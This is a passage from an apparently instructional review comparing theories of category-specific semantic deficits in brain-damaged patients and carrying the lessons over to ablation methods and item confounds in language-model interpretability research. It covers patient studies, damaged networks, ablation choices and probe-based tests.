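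Which category the same damaged networks lost first also depended on how their responses were scored. The researchers had taken the closest of the 96 concepts as the network's answer, however poor the match, so it could never respond "don't know" as patients often do. They then tried counting a response as wrong if it was too far from every concept. A lenient limit on this distance didn't change the results. A stricter limit made the late deficit for objects much larger, and with the strictest limit the networks did worse on objects than on animals throughout.

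### Checking the predictions against patients

Each of these models reproduces a deficit its designers already knew about, so the models alone can't show which account is right. In a 2003 review of published cases, Capitani and colleagues examined the predictions on which the accounts differ.

*There are facts…and then there are facts* (Mahon and Caramazza, 2003) summarises studies that looked for an association between the category a patient had lost and the type of knowledge lost. Deficits for a category did not go together with deficits for one type of knowledge. This is a serious problem for the sensory/functional account, even with the mutual support that Farah and McClelland added, because their network lost more visual than functional knowledge of living things. A network with stronger mutual support might lose both equally, but then a finding of equal loss could no longer count against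 the account.

J.B.R. is among the patients who are difficult for the sensory/functional account to explain. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and colleagues (2003) report in *Semantic Dementia with Category Specificity* that when Funnell and De Mornay Davies retested him with better-matched items, he still did worse with living things but answered questions about appearance and questions about other associations equally well. Some earlier patients had seemed to fit the account better. Gainotti and Silveri (1996) described one who had more trouble naming living things than man-made ones when a definition stressed their appearance, but not when it stressed their function. Critics objected that the living and nonliving items differed in familiarity.

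A modified version of the sensory/functional account predicted that patients with a deficit for living things would also do badly with other things that people identify by their sensory qualities. Laiacona, Capitani and Caramazza (2003), in *Category-specific semantic deficits do not reflect the sensory/functional organization of the brain*, tested this prediction and found that it failed. Their results ruled out this version of the account but were compatible with both the domain-specific and the correlated-feature accounts.

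The pattern of impaired categories favours the domain-specific account, since knowledge of animals can be impaired separately from knowledge of fruit and vegetables. The correlated-feature account more naturally predicts that knowledge of living things will be impaired together, because fruits, like animals, share many features with one another. It also does not easily explain patients such as J.J., who kept knowledge of animals while losing knowledge of almost everything else.

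Mahon and Caramazza also report that studies comparing patients at different stages of degenerative disease found no link between how severe the impairment was and which category it affected most. If correct, this finding counts against both versions of the correlated-feature account. The evidence is limited because these studies compared different people and did not follow each patient as the disease progressed.

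Semantic dementia offers another test of the sensory/functional account. In this disease, the front and lower parts of the temporal lobes waste away, and patients gradually lose their knowledge of words and objects. Rogers (2006) notes in *Anterior temporal cortex and semantic memory* that the loss typically affects all categories and appears however researchers test it, while other mental abilities remain reasonably good. Patients tend to know less about how things look than about what they are for. If poor sensory knowledge causes a deficit for living things, most of these patients should have one.

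Lambon Ralph and colleagues found that six patients with the disease had worse sensory than functional knowledge. The researchers read them two descriptions of each of 64 items, one stressing its sensory features and the other its function and associations, and asked them to name it. The patients named an average of 20.2 items from the sensory descriptions and 30.8 from the functional ones. When the patients defined words themselves, they mentioned 16% as many sensory features as healthy people did, but 50% as many functional ones.

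Only one of the six patients, K.H., had a consistent deficit for living things. Three patients seemed at first to do worse with living things when matching words to pictures, but for two of them the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for familiarity and similar factors. Another, A.T., did worse with living things in one naming test but not in matching. M.A. named 48% of both the living and the man-made things in that naming test, but on a smaller set of closely matched pictures named 17 of 30 animals and 7 of 30 man-made things.

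M.A. failed to name about half of the pictures, so the absence of a category deficit can't be explained by a mild impairment. In Farah and McClelland's network, visual damage severe enough to cause that many errors with living things left most nonliving things intact. A defender of the sensory/functional account could reply that the patients had also lost functional knowledge, and that the two losses together impaired both categories about equally. This is possible, but Farah and McClelland never damaged the visual and functional units at the same time, so their results don't show whether such damage would have this effect.

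Over a year, K.H.'s naming of living things fell from 75% to 63% and then 50%, while his naming of man-made things stayed at 91% before dropping to 81%. This is the order of loss that Tyler and Moss predict, seen here in a single patient. He had more damage on the right side of the brain than on the left, but so did C.S., who had no reliable category deficit once the researchers controlled for other factors. Lambon Ralph and colleagues also suggest that damage to the inner part of the temporal lobe may matter. M.F., an earlier patient with the same disease, had unusually heavy damage there and a clear deficit for living things. His knowledge of appearance was no worse than his other knowledge, so his deficit is also hard to explain with the sensory/functional account.

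### Replies and later revisions

Moss and Tyler argued in a 2003 letter that the domain-specific account was so loosely specified that its defenders could explain most patterns of results, making it essentially impossible to falsify. They challenged Caramazza and Mahon to say what evidence would count against it. They also pointed out that most patients are impaired even in their better-preserved categories, whereas one might expect normal performance there if the damage had removed a separate system. They thought it unlikely that any existing theory, including their own, could explain all the facts.

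Mahon and Caramazza answered that some patients, including E.W., do perform normally outside the damaged category. They explained the less selective cases by noting that natural injuries are "experiments of nature" and "can be messy". They also denied that each domain has to occupy a single region of the brain. This position is reasonable, but it makes the criticism harder to dismiss. If a domain can span several regions and the extent of the damage is uncertain, there are even more ways to explain a patient who doesn't fit the theory.

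Their better answer was to make two predictions. If the organisation of knowledge is largely inherited, people blind from birth should have the same arrangement of categories in higher visual areas as sighted people. Brain damage before a child has much experience of the world should also be able to cause a category deficit. For the second prediction, they cited a paper Farah co-wrote. Both predictions can be falsified, and both concern the claim about evolution, which evidence from adult patients cannot settle.

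The positions have since moved closer together. In their 2009 review, Mahon and Caramazza proposed that domain and sensory modality jointly constrain how the brain organises concepts. They kept the evolved domains but accepted that the type of information also matters, as Warrington and Shallice had argued.

Tyler's account has also changed. In *Understanding What We See*, Clarke and Tyler (2015) treat a deficit for living things as a failure to tell similar things apart. When patients draw animals from memory, they often include four legs, a tail and eyes but leave out the features that identify the animal, while their drawings of objects are easy to recognise. J.B.R. similarly could say only that a daffodil was a plant. Clarke and Tyler link the ability to make such distinctions to the perirhinal cortex, on the inner side of the temporal lobe. This region is more active when healthy people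 name easily confused things, and damage to it makes such things especially hard to name. Researchers can test this proposed location, but the account still doesn't explain why E.W. could tell fruits apart or why J.J. did better with animals than with furniture.

None of the accounts is generally accepted, and part of the dispute now concerns healthy brains. In 2003, Mahon and Caramazza supported the domain-specific account with brain scans in which some areas responded selectively to one category. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, accept that such results are reliable but question whether categories are the best way to describe what the areas do. They propose that visual cortex is organised around the information people need for activities such as finding their way or dealing with others. For example, the same dog is relevant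 for different reasons to a jogger who wants to avoid it and one who wants to pet it.

Ritchie and colleagues also show that comparing two categories can suggest a sharper division than exists. In scans of three people, an area that researchers regard as specialised for faces responded much more to nine face-related concepts than to nine objects. They then ranked the area's responses to all 720 concepts in the data. The responses formed a single skewed distribution, rather than the two separate groups expected if the area divided faces from everything else.

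## Choosing test items that differ only in category

J.B.R.'s scores of 6% for living things and 90% for objects suggest that he had lost a category of knowledge, but the living things on the test might have been harder. Warrington and Shallice had chosen names that were about equally common in English, which rules out word frequency as the reason. Things with equally common names can still differ in how often people come across them, how much detail a drawing of them contains and how easily people mistake them for something else. A property that varies with the one under study and could produce the same result is called a *confound*.

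### How the standard pictures differ

Most researchers took their pictures from one set of line drawings, which Snodgrass and Vanderwart published in 1980 with ratings of familiarity and visual complexity. In *Structural processing and category-specific deficits*, Marques, Raposo and Almeida cite an estimate that 90% of studies of category-specific deficits used this set, so any bias in the drawings affects most of the research.

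Marques and colleagues compared 75 drawings of living things with 137 of nonliving things. The living things had more parts and more complex contours. Their outlines also overlapped more with those of other members of their category, which makes them easier to confuse. People found the appearance of animals less familiar than that of objects or of fruits and vegetables. But living things are easier to represent with a single drawing, because examples of the same living thing, such as lemons, tend to look alike, whereas two lamps may have little in common.

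In 1992, two studies reported patients whose category-specific deficits disappeared when the test items were better matched. When Funnell and Sheridan matched living and nonliving items for familiarity, word frequency and how consistently people name each picture, their patient no longer did disproportionately badly with living things. Stewart, Parkin and Hunkin matched items for word frequency, familiarity and visual complexity, and got the same result with a patient recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, the infection J.B.R. had had.

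In *A spurious category-specific visual agnosia for living things* (1993), Gaffan and Heywood produced the pattern in subjects without brain damage. They flashed line drawings to healthy people, who made more errors identifying living things than nonliving ones. They then trained healthy monkeys to tell the same drawings apart, with food as the reward, and the monkeys made many more errors among the living things. The monkeys knew no names for the drawings, so difficult words could not have caused their errors. Gaffan and Heywood concluded that living things look more alike than nonliving things do, so a general impairment of vision can resemble the loss of a category.

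This explanation works best for patients with visual agnosia, who have trouble recognising things by sight. It cannot account for J.B.R.'s whole deficit, because he did almost as badly when he heard the names of living things instead of seeing drawings. Low familiarity, however, could make both tests harder.

### Whether the category effect survives

Matching discards every item that has no counterpart in the other category. A regression can use all the items and estimate the effect of each property separately:

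score = *a* + *b*₁ × category + *b*₂ × familiarity + *b*₃ × complexity + …

Here *b*₁ estimates how much the patient's scores differ between living and nonliving things that are equal on every other property in the equation. If the confounds explain the whole deficit, *b*₁ should be close to zero.

Farah (1991), in *The functional architecture of visual object recognition*, recalls that she, McMullen and Meyer expected that result. They analysed two patients' attempts to name a large number of drawings, taking into account ratings of complexity, familiarity, confusability, name frequency and name specificity. Some of these properties predicted the patients' errors, but category still had a highly significant effect after the researchers allowed for the other properties and their interactions.

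Marques and colleagues later reanalysed data from the same two patients, L.H. and M.B., with more detailed measures of the drawings. Category and familiarity had effects of about the same size. On a common scale, their coefficients were 0.37 and 0.36 in size for M.B., and 0.29 and 0.28 for L.H. Both patients therefore had a real category effect, but a test comparing unfamiliar animals with familiar tools would have exaggerated it.

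A regression can only adjust for properties that someone has measured. Farah accepts that the effect might come from some feature closely correlated with being alive, and her network with McClelland shows how a difference in the amount of visual knowledge could produce such an effect. Regression also gives imprecise estimates when two properties almost always occur together. If nearly every unfamiliar item on a test is an animal, the data contain little information about which of the two properties matters.

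The disappearance of deficits in 1992 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because matched sets are often small and a patient's score on a small set varies a good deal by chance. In 1996, Farah, Meyer and McMullen gave two patients the same set of pictures but repeated the test more often, and the deficits for living things remained. Gainotti and Silveri and, separately, Kurbat also found category effects after controlling for the rated properties. Patients with the reverse deficit are also a problem for the critics, because the greater difficulty of items from living categories cannot explain why J.J. did better with animals than with most other things.

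### J.B.R.'s retest

Funnell and De Mornay Davies retested J.B.R. in 1996 and found that his deficit for living things appeared only with less familiar items. This fits his earlier success with some of the more typical animals. Familiarity alone cannot explain the result, because he would then have done just as badly with unfamiliar nonliving things.

The researchers could only see this pattern by *crossing* the two properties, which means testing every combination. The invented scores below show the results different causes would produce.

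| Cause of the errors | Familiar animals | Unfamiliar animals | Familiar tools | Unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity only | 90% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Category only | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Category, but only for unfamiliar things | 90% | 40% | 90% | 90% |

A test that used only unfamiliar animals and familiar tools would give 40% and 90% in all three cases. Matching the categories for familiarity would not necessarily help. If the researchers had used only very familiar animals and tools, they would have missed the deficit of the patient in the last row.

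### Differences that remain after matching

Adorni and Proverbio (2009), in *New insights into name category-related effects*, took unusual care to match 50 animal names with 50 plant names. The two sets had similar average length (5.98 and 6.20 letters), word frequency (21.53 and 22.82) and familiarity (3.92 and 4.05 on a five-point scale). Each set had four subcategories and included things people eat, as well as very large and very small examples.

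Healthy volunteers then decided whether strings of letters were real words. They were more accurate with the animal names, and their brain responses to the two sets differed within about 200 milliseconds. Adorni and Proverbio suggest that animals may be easier because they mattered more for survival, but in their subtitle they raise another possibility, that people learn the two kinds of word at different ages. The sets also differed slightly in how easily people could imagine the things named, with averages of 3.97 and 4.15. This difference, about a third of a standard deviation, was not statistically significant, but it may be enough to affect a small difference in accuracy.

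Published ratings therefore can't replace testing healthy people on the same items. In *Illusions of Normality*, a critique of how researchers measure these deficits, Laws lists the lack of such control data as a common failing. Average ratings can also be wrong for a particular patient, since a farmer is familiar with different animals than an office worker is.

### The same confounds in language models

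The questions researchers use to test two abilities of a language model can also differ in many ways besides the ability they test. Some of these differences involve *tokens*, the short pieces into which a model divides text.

| Confound | How it could imitate a selective deficit |
|---|---|
| Frequency in the training data | Damage may disrupt rarely encountered facts more easily |
| Question difficulty | Damage may first affect questions that the intact model only just gets right |
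| Prompt length and format | The component may help with long prompts or multiple-choice layouts |
| Number of tokens in the answer | A longer answer gives a damaged model more chances to make an error |
| Shared vocabulary | The component may respond to a word that recurs in one set of questions |

The number of tokens in an answer can matter even if damage affects every token equally. Suppose an intact model has a 90% chance of producing each token correctly, and ablation lowers this to 80%. Its accuracy on one-token answers falls from 90% to 80%. On three-token answers, it falls from 0.9³ to 0.8³, or from about 73% to 51%. If the animals on the test have three-token names and the tools have one-token names, the ablation will seem to impair knowledge of animals about twice as much as knowledge of tools.

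The ablation studies discussed so far control some of these confounds. Yang and colleagues used only pictures that their intact model had named correctly, though these could still differ in difficulty. Pairs of sentences such as those about "the keys" and "the key" are much more closely matched, because they have the same format and nearly the same words. Counterfactual ablation, which Han and colleagues used, makes use of this kind of contrast. Such pairs are harder to find for broad abilities, because changing a single word can't turn a physics question into a grammar question.

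### Separating culture from language

Some confounds are difficult to match because they are so closely tied to the property of interest. For example, most of a model's training text about Iranian customs may be in Persian, so a component that responds to this text could be responding to the culture or to the language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two in four models, using six languages and a culture associated with each.

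They first looked for units specific to a language. For each unit, they measured how often its activation was above zero in Wikipedia text in each language, then divided each of these rates by their total to get shares that add up to one. From the shares they calculated the *entropy*, a number that is high when the shares are even and low when one language dominates:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each language's share

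A unit that is active equally often in all six languages has an entropy of 1.79, using natural logarithms. A unit that is active for 50% of Persian tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other languages has an entropy of 0.72. The researchers selected the 1% of units with the lowest entropy. They then repeated the calculation with cultural texts, including proverbs, survey statements and fairy tales, to find units specific to each culture.

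Finally, the researchers removed from each culture's set any unit that was also in the set for the associated language. On average, 56.7% of the culture units remained, and the researchers called these "pure" culture neurons. They zero-ablated these neurons and measured the change in *perplexity*, which rises when a model predicts text less well. In one of the models, Llama 3.1, ablating the pure culture neurons raised perplexity about 76.3% as much as ablating all the culture units did. It had little effect on texts from the other cultures, and ablating the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

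Namazifard and Galke conclude that models represent much of their cultural knowledge separately from language. Their results show that ablating culture units has selective effects, but they identified these units by subtracting language-specific units from those active on cultural texts, rather than by using texts that vary culture and language independently. The subtraction depends on the cutoff, so a unit that just misses the most language-specific 1% can still count as purely cultural. They also used Wikipedia to find the language units and different kinds of text to find the culture units. A unit that responds to informal or poetic Persian might rarely be active on Wikipedia but often active on the cultural texts, and so be mistaken for a culture unit.

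The ablation results don't show whether the units are specific to a culture or to a language, because the researchers tested the damaged models only on the cultural texts. Texts from another culture were also associated with another language, so ablating either kind of unit would be expected to have small effects on them. The random-ablation control shows that the number of ablated units was not responsible for the results, but it doesn't show which property of the text was. A test that crossed culture with language would use four kinds of text.

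| Text | Prediction if the units serve Persian | Prediction if the units serve Iranian culture |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian customs, in Persian | Higher perplexity | Higher perplexity |
| Iranian customs, in English | No change | Higher perplexity |
| British customs, in Persian | Higher perplexity | No change |
| British customs, in English | No change | No change |

Only the second and third rows distinguish the two explanations. Translation could supply these texts, but it introduces confounds in word frequency and length that researchers would still need to check. For example, the name of an Iranian dish may be rarer in English text and take more tokens.

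### A procedure for choosing items

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a component serves knowledge of animals more than knowledge of tools.

1. Match the animal and tool questions for format, length, number of answer tokens and frequency in the training data. If the training data are not public, frequency in another large body of text is a rough substitute. Report the averages and how much the items vary, since a nonsignificant difference may still be large enough to matter.
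2. Cross category with the confounds that seem most likely to matter. For frequency, this means including common and rare animals as well as common and rare tools.
3. Test the intact model on every item. If it already does worse with animals, the ablation may have enlarged an existing difference in difficulty. Equal scores are reassuring only if they are not so close to 100% that they conceal such a difference.
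4. Calculate how much the ablation lowers the score on each item, and use a regression to predict this drop from category and the confounds together. Include the interaction between category and frequency, because an effect confined to rare animals, like J.B.R.'s deficit, could otherwise look like a weak effect on all animals.
5. Run the same regression after random ablations. If category predicts the drop just as strongly, the difference probably comes from the items or from general damage, and gives no reason to link the chosen component with animals.

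## Choosing how to disable a component

Herpes simplex encephalitis and semantic dementia both damage the front of the temporal lobes, and both can impair patients' knowledge of what things are, but they affect categories differently. Encephalitis accounts for nearly half of the published cases in which patients do worse with living things than with nonliving things. Only one of 30 semantic dementia patients tested with suitable controls showed this pattern.

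Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, proposed that semantic dementia and herpes simplex virus encephalitis affect much the same tissue but damage it in different ways. If so, how a researcher disables part of a network could matter as much as which part they disable.

### The same region damaged in two ways

Lambon Ralph and colleagues compared seven patients with encephalitis and seven with semantic dementia. The groups had similar overall comprehension, averaging 90% and 86% respectively in word-picture matching. All the patients with encephalitis, but only four of those with semantic dementia, then named pictures of 30 animals and 30 man-made things, matched for familiarity, word frequency and other properties. Those with encephalitis named 61% of the animals and 83% of the man-made things, and six of the seven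 had a reliable deficit for animals. Those with semantic dementia named 45% of the animals and 40% of the man-made things, and none did reliably worse with animals.

The researchers then built a network with visual units, verbal units and a central layer between them that represented the front of the temporal lobes. The network learned 30 invented animals and 30 invented man-made objects. Each category had six groups of five similar items. The animal groups resembled one another more than the object groups did, a difference much like those in the correlated-feature account.

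In some runs they severed a random share of the central layer's connections, and in others they kept all the connections but added random noise to their weights. They chose the amount of damage that brought the network's word-picture matching score closest to a particular patient's. Severing connections impaired naming about equally for both categories, as in semantic dementia. Adding noise impaired naming more for animals, as in encephalitis.

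Lambon Ralph and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity between animals. Noise distorts signals without weakening them, so the network still gives an answer but tends to confuse similar things, such as animals. Severing connections also weakens the signals, and the similarity between animals then partly helps, because even a weak signal can bring the network close to the right group. With man-made things, a weak signal may produce no name at all.

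The researchers had chosen noise because they expected it to impair animals more, so the match with encephalitis is weak evidence by itself. They therefore tested three further predictions on the patients:

- Patients with semantic dementia should name fewer pictures than patients with encephalitis whose comprehension is equally good.
- Their errors should more often be silence or a broad category, while patients with encephalitis should more often name a similar thing.
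- The category difference in encephalitis should shrink when patients have to give specific names such as "kingfisher" or "Rolls Royce", because makes of car resemble one another as closely as kinds of bird do.

The results agreed with all three. On the test of specific names, the patients with encephalitis scored 28% for animals and 34% for man-made things, but the difference was not reliable. With seven patients and 14 items of each kind, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

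Lambon Ralph and Rogers later worked with Lang Chen on a different explanation, based on the location of the damage. *Précis of White matter connectivity explains category-specific brain activation and impairment* describes a network whose layout follows the connections that brain scans show between regions. Chen always damaged the network by removing random connections, but varied where they were removed. Removing connections to and from the front of the temporal lobes impaired both categories. Removing only those between that region and part of an area further back impaired mainly animals, as in encephalitis. Removing connections between the temporal and parietal lobes caused a small deficit for man-made things, which doctors have seen in patients after tumour surgery there. Both models reproduce the difference between the diseases, so reproducing it can't establish whether the kind of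 damage or its location is responsible.

### A deficit that reverses with the training data

*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) examined whether the effects of severed connections and noise depend on what the network has learned. The researchers trained a published version of the same type of network on two sets of 48 items. Each set had eight items from each of six categories (birds, mammals, fruits, tools, vehicles and household objects), and each item was described by 216 features that were either present or absent.

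One set came with the software. Guest and colleagues generated the other from a template that gave the probability of each feature in each category, taken from an earlier paper on the model. In both sets, animals had more features than artefacts and were more similar to one another.

The researchers trained 20 networks on each set, each starting from different random weights. They damaged every network in four ways: severing connections, adding noise to the weights, removing units from the central layer, and multiplying all the weights by the same fraction, which they call scaling. They gradually increased the damage and tested how many animals and artefacts each network could still name from their visual features.

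This produced two curves for each network, showing accuracy with animals and with artefacts as damage increased. Guest and colleagues measured the area between them, counting it as positive where the artefact curve was higher and negative where the animal curve was higher. The measure uses every level of damage, so the researcher can't pick the level with the most striking difference. But positive and negative areas cancel out if the curves cross, as they did in the network of Greer and colleagues.

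The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the average area across the 20 networks. An interval entirely above zero means artefacts survived reliably better, and one entirely below zero means animals did.

| Kind of damage | Trained on the software's set | Trained on the template set |
|---|---|---|
| Severing connections | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Adding noise to weights | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
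| Removing units | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Scaling weights | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

Removing units, the closest of the four methods to ablation, caused a small deficit for animals with one training set and a small deficit for artefacts with the other. Scaling the weights also had opposite effects with the two sets. Severing connections impaired both categories about equally with the software's set, as Lambon Ralph and colleagues had found, but caused a larger deficit for artefacts with the template set. Only adding noise caused a larger deficit for animals with both sets.

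Guest and colleagues also checked whether their template set was unusual by generating 19 more sets from the same template and training one network on each of the 20. After severing connections, the average area was −0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.006, so animals still generally survived better. After removing units, it was −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the direction of the effect could easily differ from one set to the next. The narrow interval in the table came from 20 networks that had all learned the same items. Retraining from new random weights shows how much the starting weights affect the result, but not how much the training data do.

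The reversal seems to come mainly from the number of features. Animals had about 42 features each in the software's set and 36 in the template set, while artefacts had similar numbers in both. When the researchers used template-based sets in which animals had about as many features as in the software's set, the networks behaved like those trained on the software's set. They conclude that having many features and being easily confused have opposite effects when connections are severed. The two categories are therefore equally impaired only if these effects balance.

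Their results also cast doubt on the idea that severing connections mainly weakens signals. About half the weights in the trained networks were negative, so cutting connections at random removed about as much inhibition as excitation. Scaling should weaken signals more directly, but it did not produce the equal deficit this idea predicts.

The kind of damage mattered much less in the second model that Guest and colleagues tested, which had learned the sequences of actions for making coffee and tea. They trained 12 networks and damaged them in the same four ways, and also by adding noise to activations. Every kind of damage except scaling tended to cause errors between stages of the task, such as after adding sugar. When these kinds of damage were mild, the networks mostly left out stages when making coffee and inserted extra ones when making tea. Scaling caused no errors until the weights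 fell below a threshold, and then it caused only omissions.

Guest and colleagues trace these errors to the training data too. Making coffee included adding cream but making tea did not, so a network that slipped from coffee to tea left out the cream, and one that slipped from tea to coffee added it. A researcher therefore can't know whether a result depends on the method of damage without trying more than one.

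The kind of damage may also explain part of the disagreement over whether damaged language models make errors like those of people with aphasia. Yang and colleagues, who found close matches, multiplied each affected weight by a random factor that varied enough to reverse the sign of about 18% to 31% of these weights, depending on the setting. Roll and colleagues, who set weights to zero, found symptoms in different proportions from those seen in people with aphasia. The two studies differed in other ways too.

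### What a replacement value removes and adds

The value that replaces a component's activation can itself cause harm. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information about the input *deletion* and the effect of misleading information in the new value *spoofing*. The new value may cause later layers to treat the input as a different one. It may also conflict with the rest of the network's activity and produce a state that never occurred in training. Researchers usually want to measure deletion, but a drop in the score includes both effects.

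In the earlier example, a unit's activation is 7 for "the keys", 3 for "the key" and 4 on average. If its activation is never close to zero in ordinary text, zero ablation sends the later layers a more extreme signal than any singular noun would. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that an unusual zero can act as a strong signal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task can disrupt relevant ones, because all components share the residual stream.

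*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes information that varies across the texts used to calculate the average and preserves whatever is constant across them. If a researcher averages a component's activation over questions about animals, the replacement may still indicate that the question is about an animal. Averaging over questions about both animals and tools would remove that information. The mean can also be a value that never occurs. If a unit's activation is always either 0 or 8, its mean might be 4, which the later layers have never received from it.

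Counterfactual ablation usually keeps the network closest to its normal activity, because the two inputs are so similar. But the replacement value of 3 indicates a singular noun while other components still indicate that "keys" is plural, a combination the network may never have encountered. If it now writes "is", the cause could be the false information rather than the loss of the true information. The method also can't detect a contribution that is the same for both inputs, such as marking the word as a noun.

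Li and Janson try to reduce spoofing by searching for the constant that does the least harm. If M(*x*) is the intact network's output for input *x*, and M(*x*, *a*) is its output when the component's activation is fixed at *a*, they choose

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average difference between M(*x*, *a*) and M(*x*)

*Optimal ablation* gives the component the same activation for every input, so the component carries no information about which input the network received. Zero and mean ablation also use a constant, so they delete the same information. Any harm they cause beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

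Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences where one named person gives something to another and the model must supply the recipient's name. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the zeros inserted in its place.

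The methods also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation is also an imperfect measure of deletion, because a constant fitted to the test sentences can preserve what those sentences have in common, as a mean can.

In some studies the choice of ablation method makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 that mattered most for a set of maths word problems reduced accuracy by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads.

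Roll and colleagues found that zeroing weights had almost the same effect as replacing them with the average weight, which was very close to zero. This doesn't justify zeroing activations, whose average may be far from zero. Replacing the weights with separate averages for each row or column of the weight matrix made the generated text more variable.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used mean ablation for its main results and found zero ablation less consistent. With one method of selecting attention heads in a Llama model, zeroing all the other heads preserved 69.9% of the model's accuracy, which suggests that the selected heads accounted for most of its performance. But zeroing the selected heads reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper notes that other heads may duplicate what the selected heads do, or that zeroing the unselected heads may have removed some that interfered with the task.

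### Information that survives its own deletion

Researchers often use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a layer's activations, to find the direction in activation space that carries the property. They then ablate that direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

Here *h* is the layer's list of activations, *w* is a direction of length one, and *h* · *w* measures how far the activations extend along that direction. Researchers take a fall in the model's accuracy as evidence that the model needed the property, and they may conclude that it didn't if accuracy stays the same.

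In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the ablation doesn't remove the property from the layer. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a sequence had an odd or even number of 1s and counting open brackets. After ablating the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In one network on the odd-or-even task, the original probe was right 98.7% of the time and the new one 98.8%. In another network, both probes were 100% accurate on the bracket task.

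Jiang gives a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a layer stores a property *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses only the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second copy. If the later layers use the first copy, the model fails even though the information is still in the layer. If they use the second, accuracy doesn't change, even though the model depends on the property.

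Warrington and McCarthy had to infer from V.E.R.'s and Y.O.T.'s answers that the two women still had knowledge they couldn't reach. In a network, researchers can check for such knowledge by training another probe.

Jiang's correction uses an existing method called *iterative nullspace projection*. The researcher trains a probe, removes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no probe does better than chance. The researcher then removes all these directions at once while the model performs the task. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions.

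Removing one direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy on the odd-or-even task and on another that involved tracking a sequence of rearrangements. Jiang tested five types of network on both tasks. In nine of these ten combinations, however, removing the full set of directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance, while removing random directions eliminated no more than 3.9%. The near-zero effects of removing one direction had made properties that the networks relied on look unimportant.

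The corrected test can also give a negative result. In one network, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy on the odd-or-even task to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, but the network still performed the task as well as before. Its performance evidently didn't depend on a simple probe being able to read that information at that layer.

The correction works less well when a property is spread across most of a layer. On the bracket task, the probes still performed above chance after Jiang removed 100 of the 128 available directions. Removing 100 random directions also reduced accuracy above chance by between 31% and 64%. Jiang therefore compared removing 32 directions instead. The transformer's accuracy above chance fell by 83% when the directions came from probes and by 4% when they were random.

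Two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% on the odd-or-even task, compared with less than 3% when random directions were removed. But the procedure rarely removed all the readable information from these models within its limit of 256 directions.

Even when every probe fails, more complex classifiers may still detect the property. The removed directions may also carry other information that the task requires. Removing the same number of random directions controls for the number removed, but not for this other information.

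### Checking the method

Researchers can learn from disagreements between methods of disabling a component. Suppose a component seems to help a model answer questions about animals, and ablating random components does little harm. The table shows how a researcher might follow up different results.

| Effect on accuracy | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Only zero ablation lowers it | Zero is an unusual value for this component | Compare zero with the component's normal range |
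| Zero and mean ablation lower it, but counterfactual ablation doesn't | The component carries something that both inputs share, such as the question format | Use pairs of inputs that differ in that respect |
| Counterfactual ablation lowers it, but mean ablation doesn't | Information from the contrasting input misleads the model | See whether the wrong answers would be right for the contrasting input |
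| No method lowers it | The component isn't needed, the information is also available elsewhere, or self-repair hides the loss | Train a new probe on the activations after ablation |

Han and colleagues repeated their analysis of one model with all three methods, and Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation after using zero ablation. These checks take little compute because they don't require retraining the model. But they don't test whether the result would hold in a model trained on different data, and a change in training data reversed the deficit in the networks that Guest and colleagues studied. Researchers can train several versions of a small model on different samples of data. Doing this for a large model usually takes too much compute, so researchers should limit their conclusion to the model they tested.

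Researchers who run an ablation study should report the replacement value, the texts used to compute any average, and the results of every method they tried. If they try three methods and publish only the one that shows the clearest difference between animals and tools, readers can't tell whether the other two showed a smaller difference, none, or the reverse.

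## Deciding whether a difference in scores is a real dissociation

Suppose ablating a component lowers a model's accuracy by 14 percentage points on questions about tools and by 34 points on questions about animals. The researcher can't yet conclude that the component matters more for animals, because equal damage to both abilities can lower the two scores by different amounts. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with patients.

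### Classical, strong and trend dissociations

Tim Shallice, who studied J.B.R. with Warrington, distinguished three kinds of single dissociation in a 1988 book.

| Kind | Weaker task | Better task | Difference between the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Impaired | Within the healthy range | Statistically significant |
| Strong | Impaired | Also impaired | Statistically significant |
| Trend | Impaired | Also impaired | Not statistically significant |

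E.W. showed a classical dissociation if, as Mahon and Caramazza report, she performed normally with everything except animals. S.B.Y. showed a strong dissociation, since in the main test he could define only about half of the objects and none of the living things. Shallice considered a trend dissociation too weak to support conclusions about how the mind is organised.

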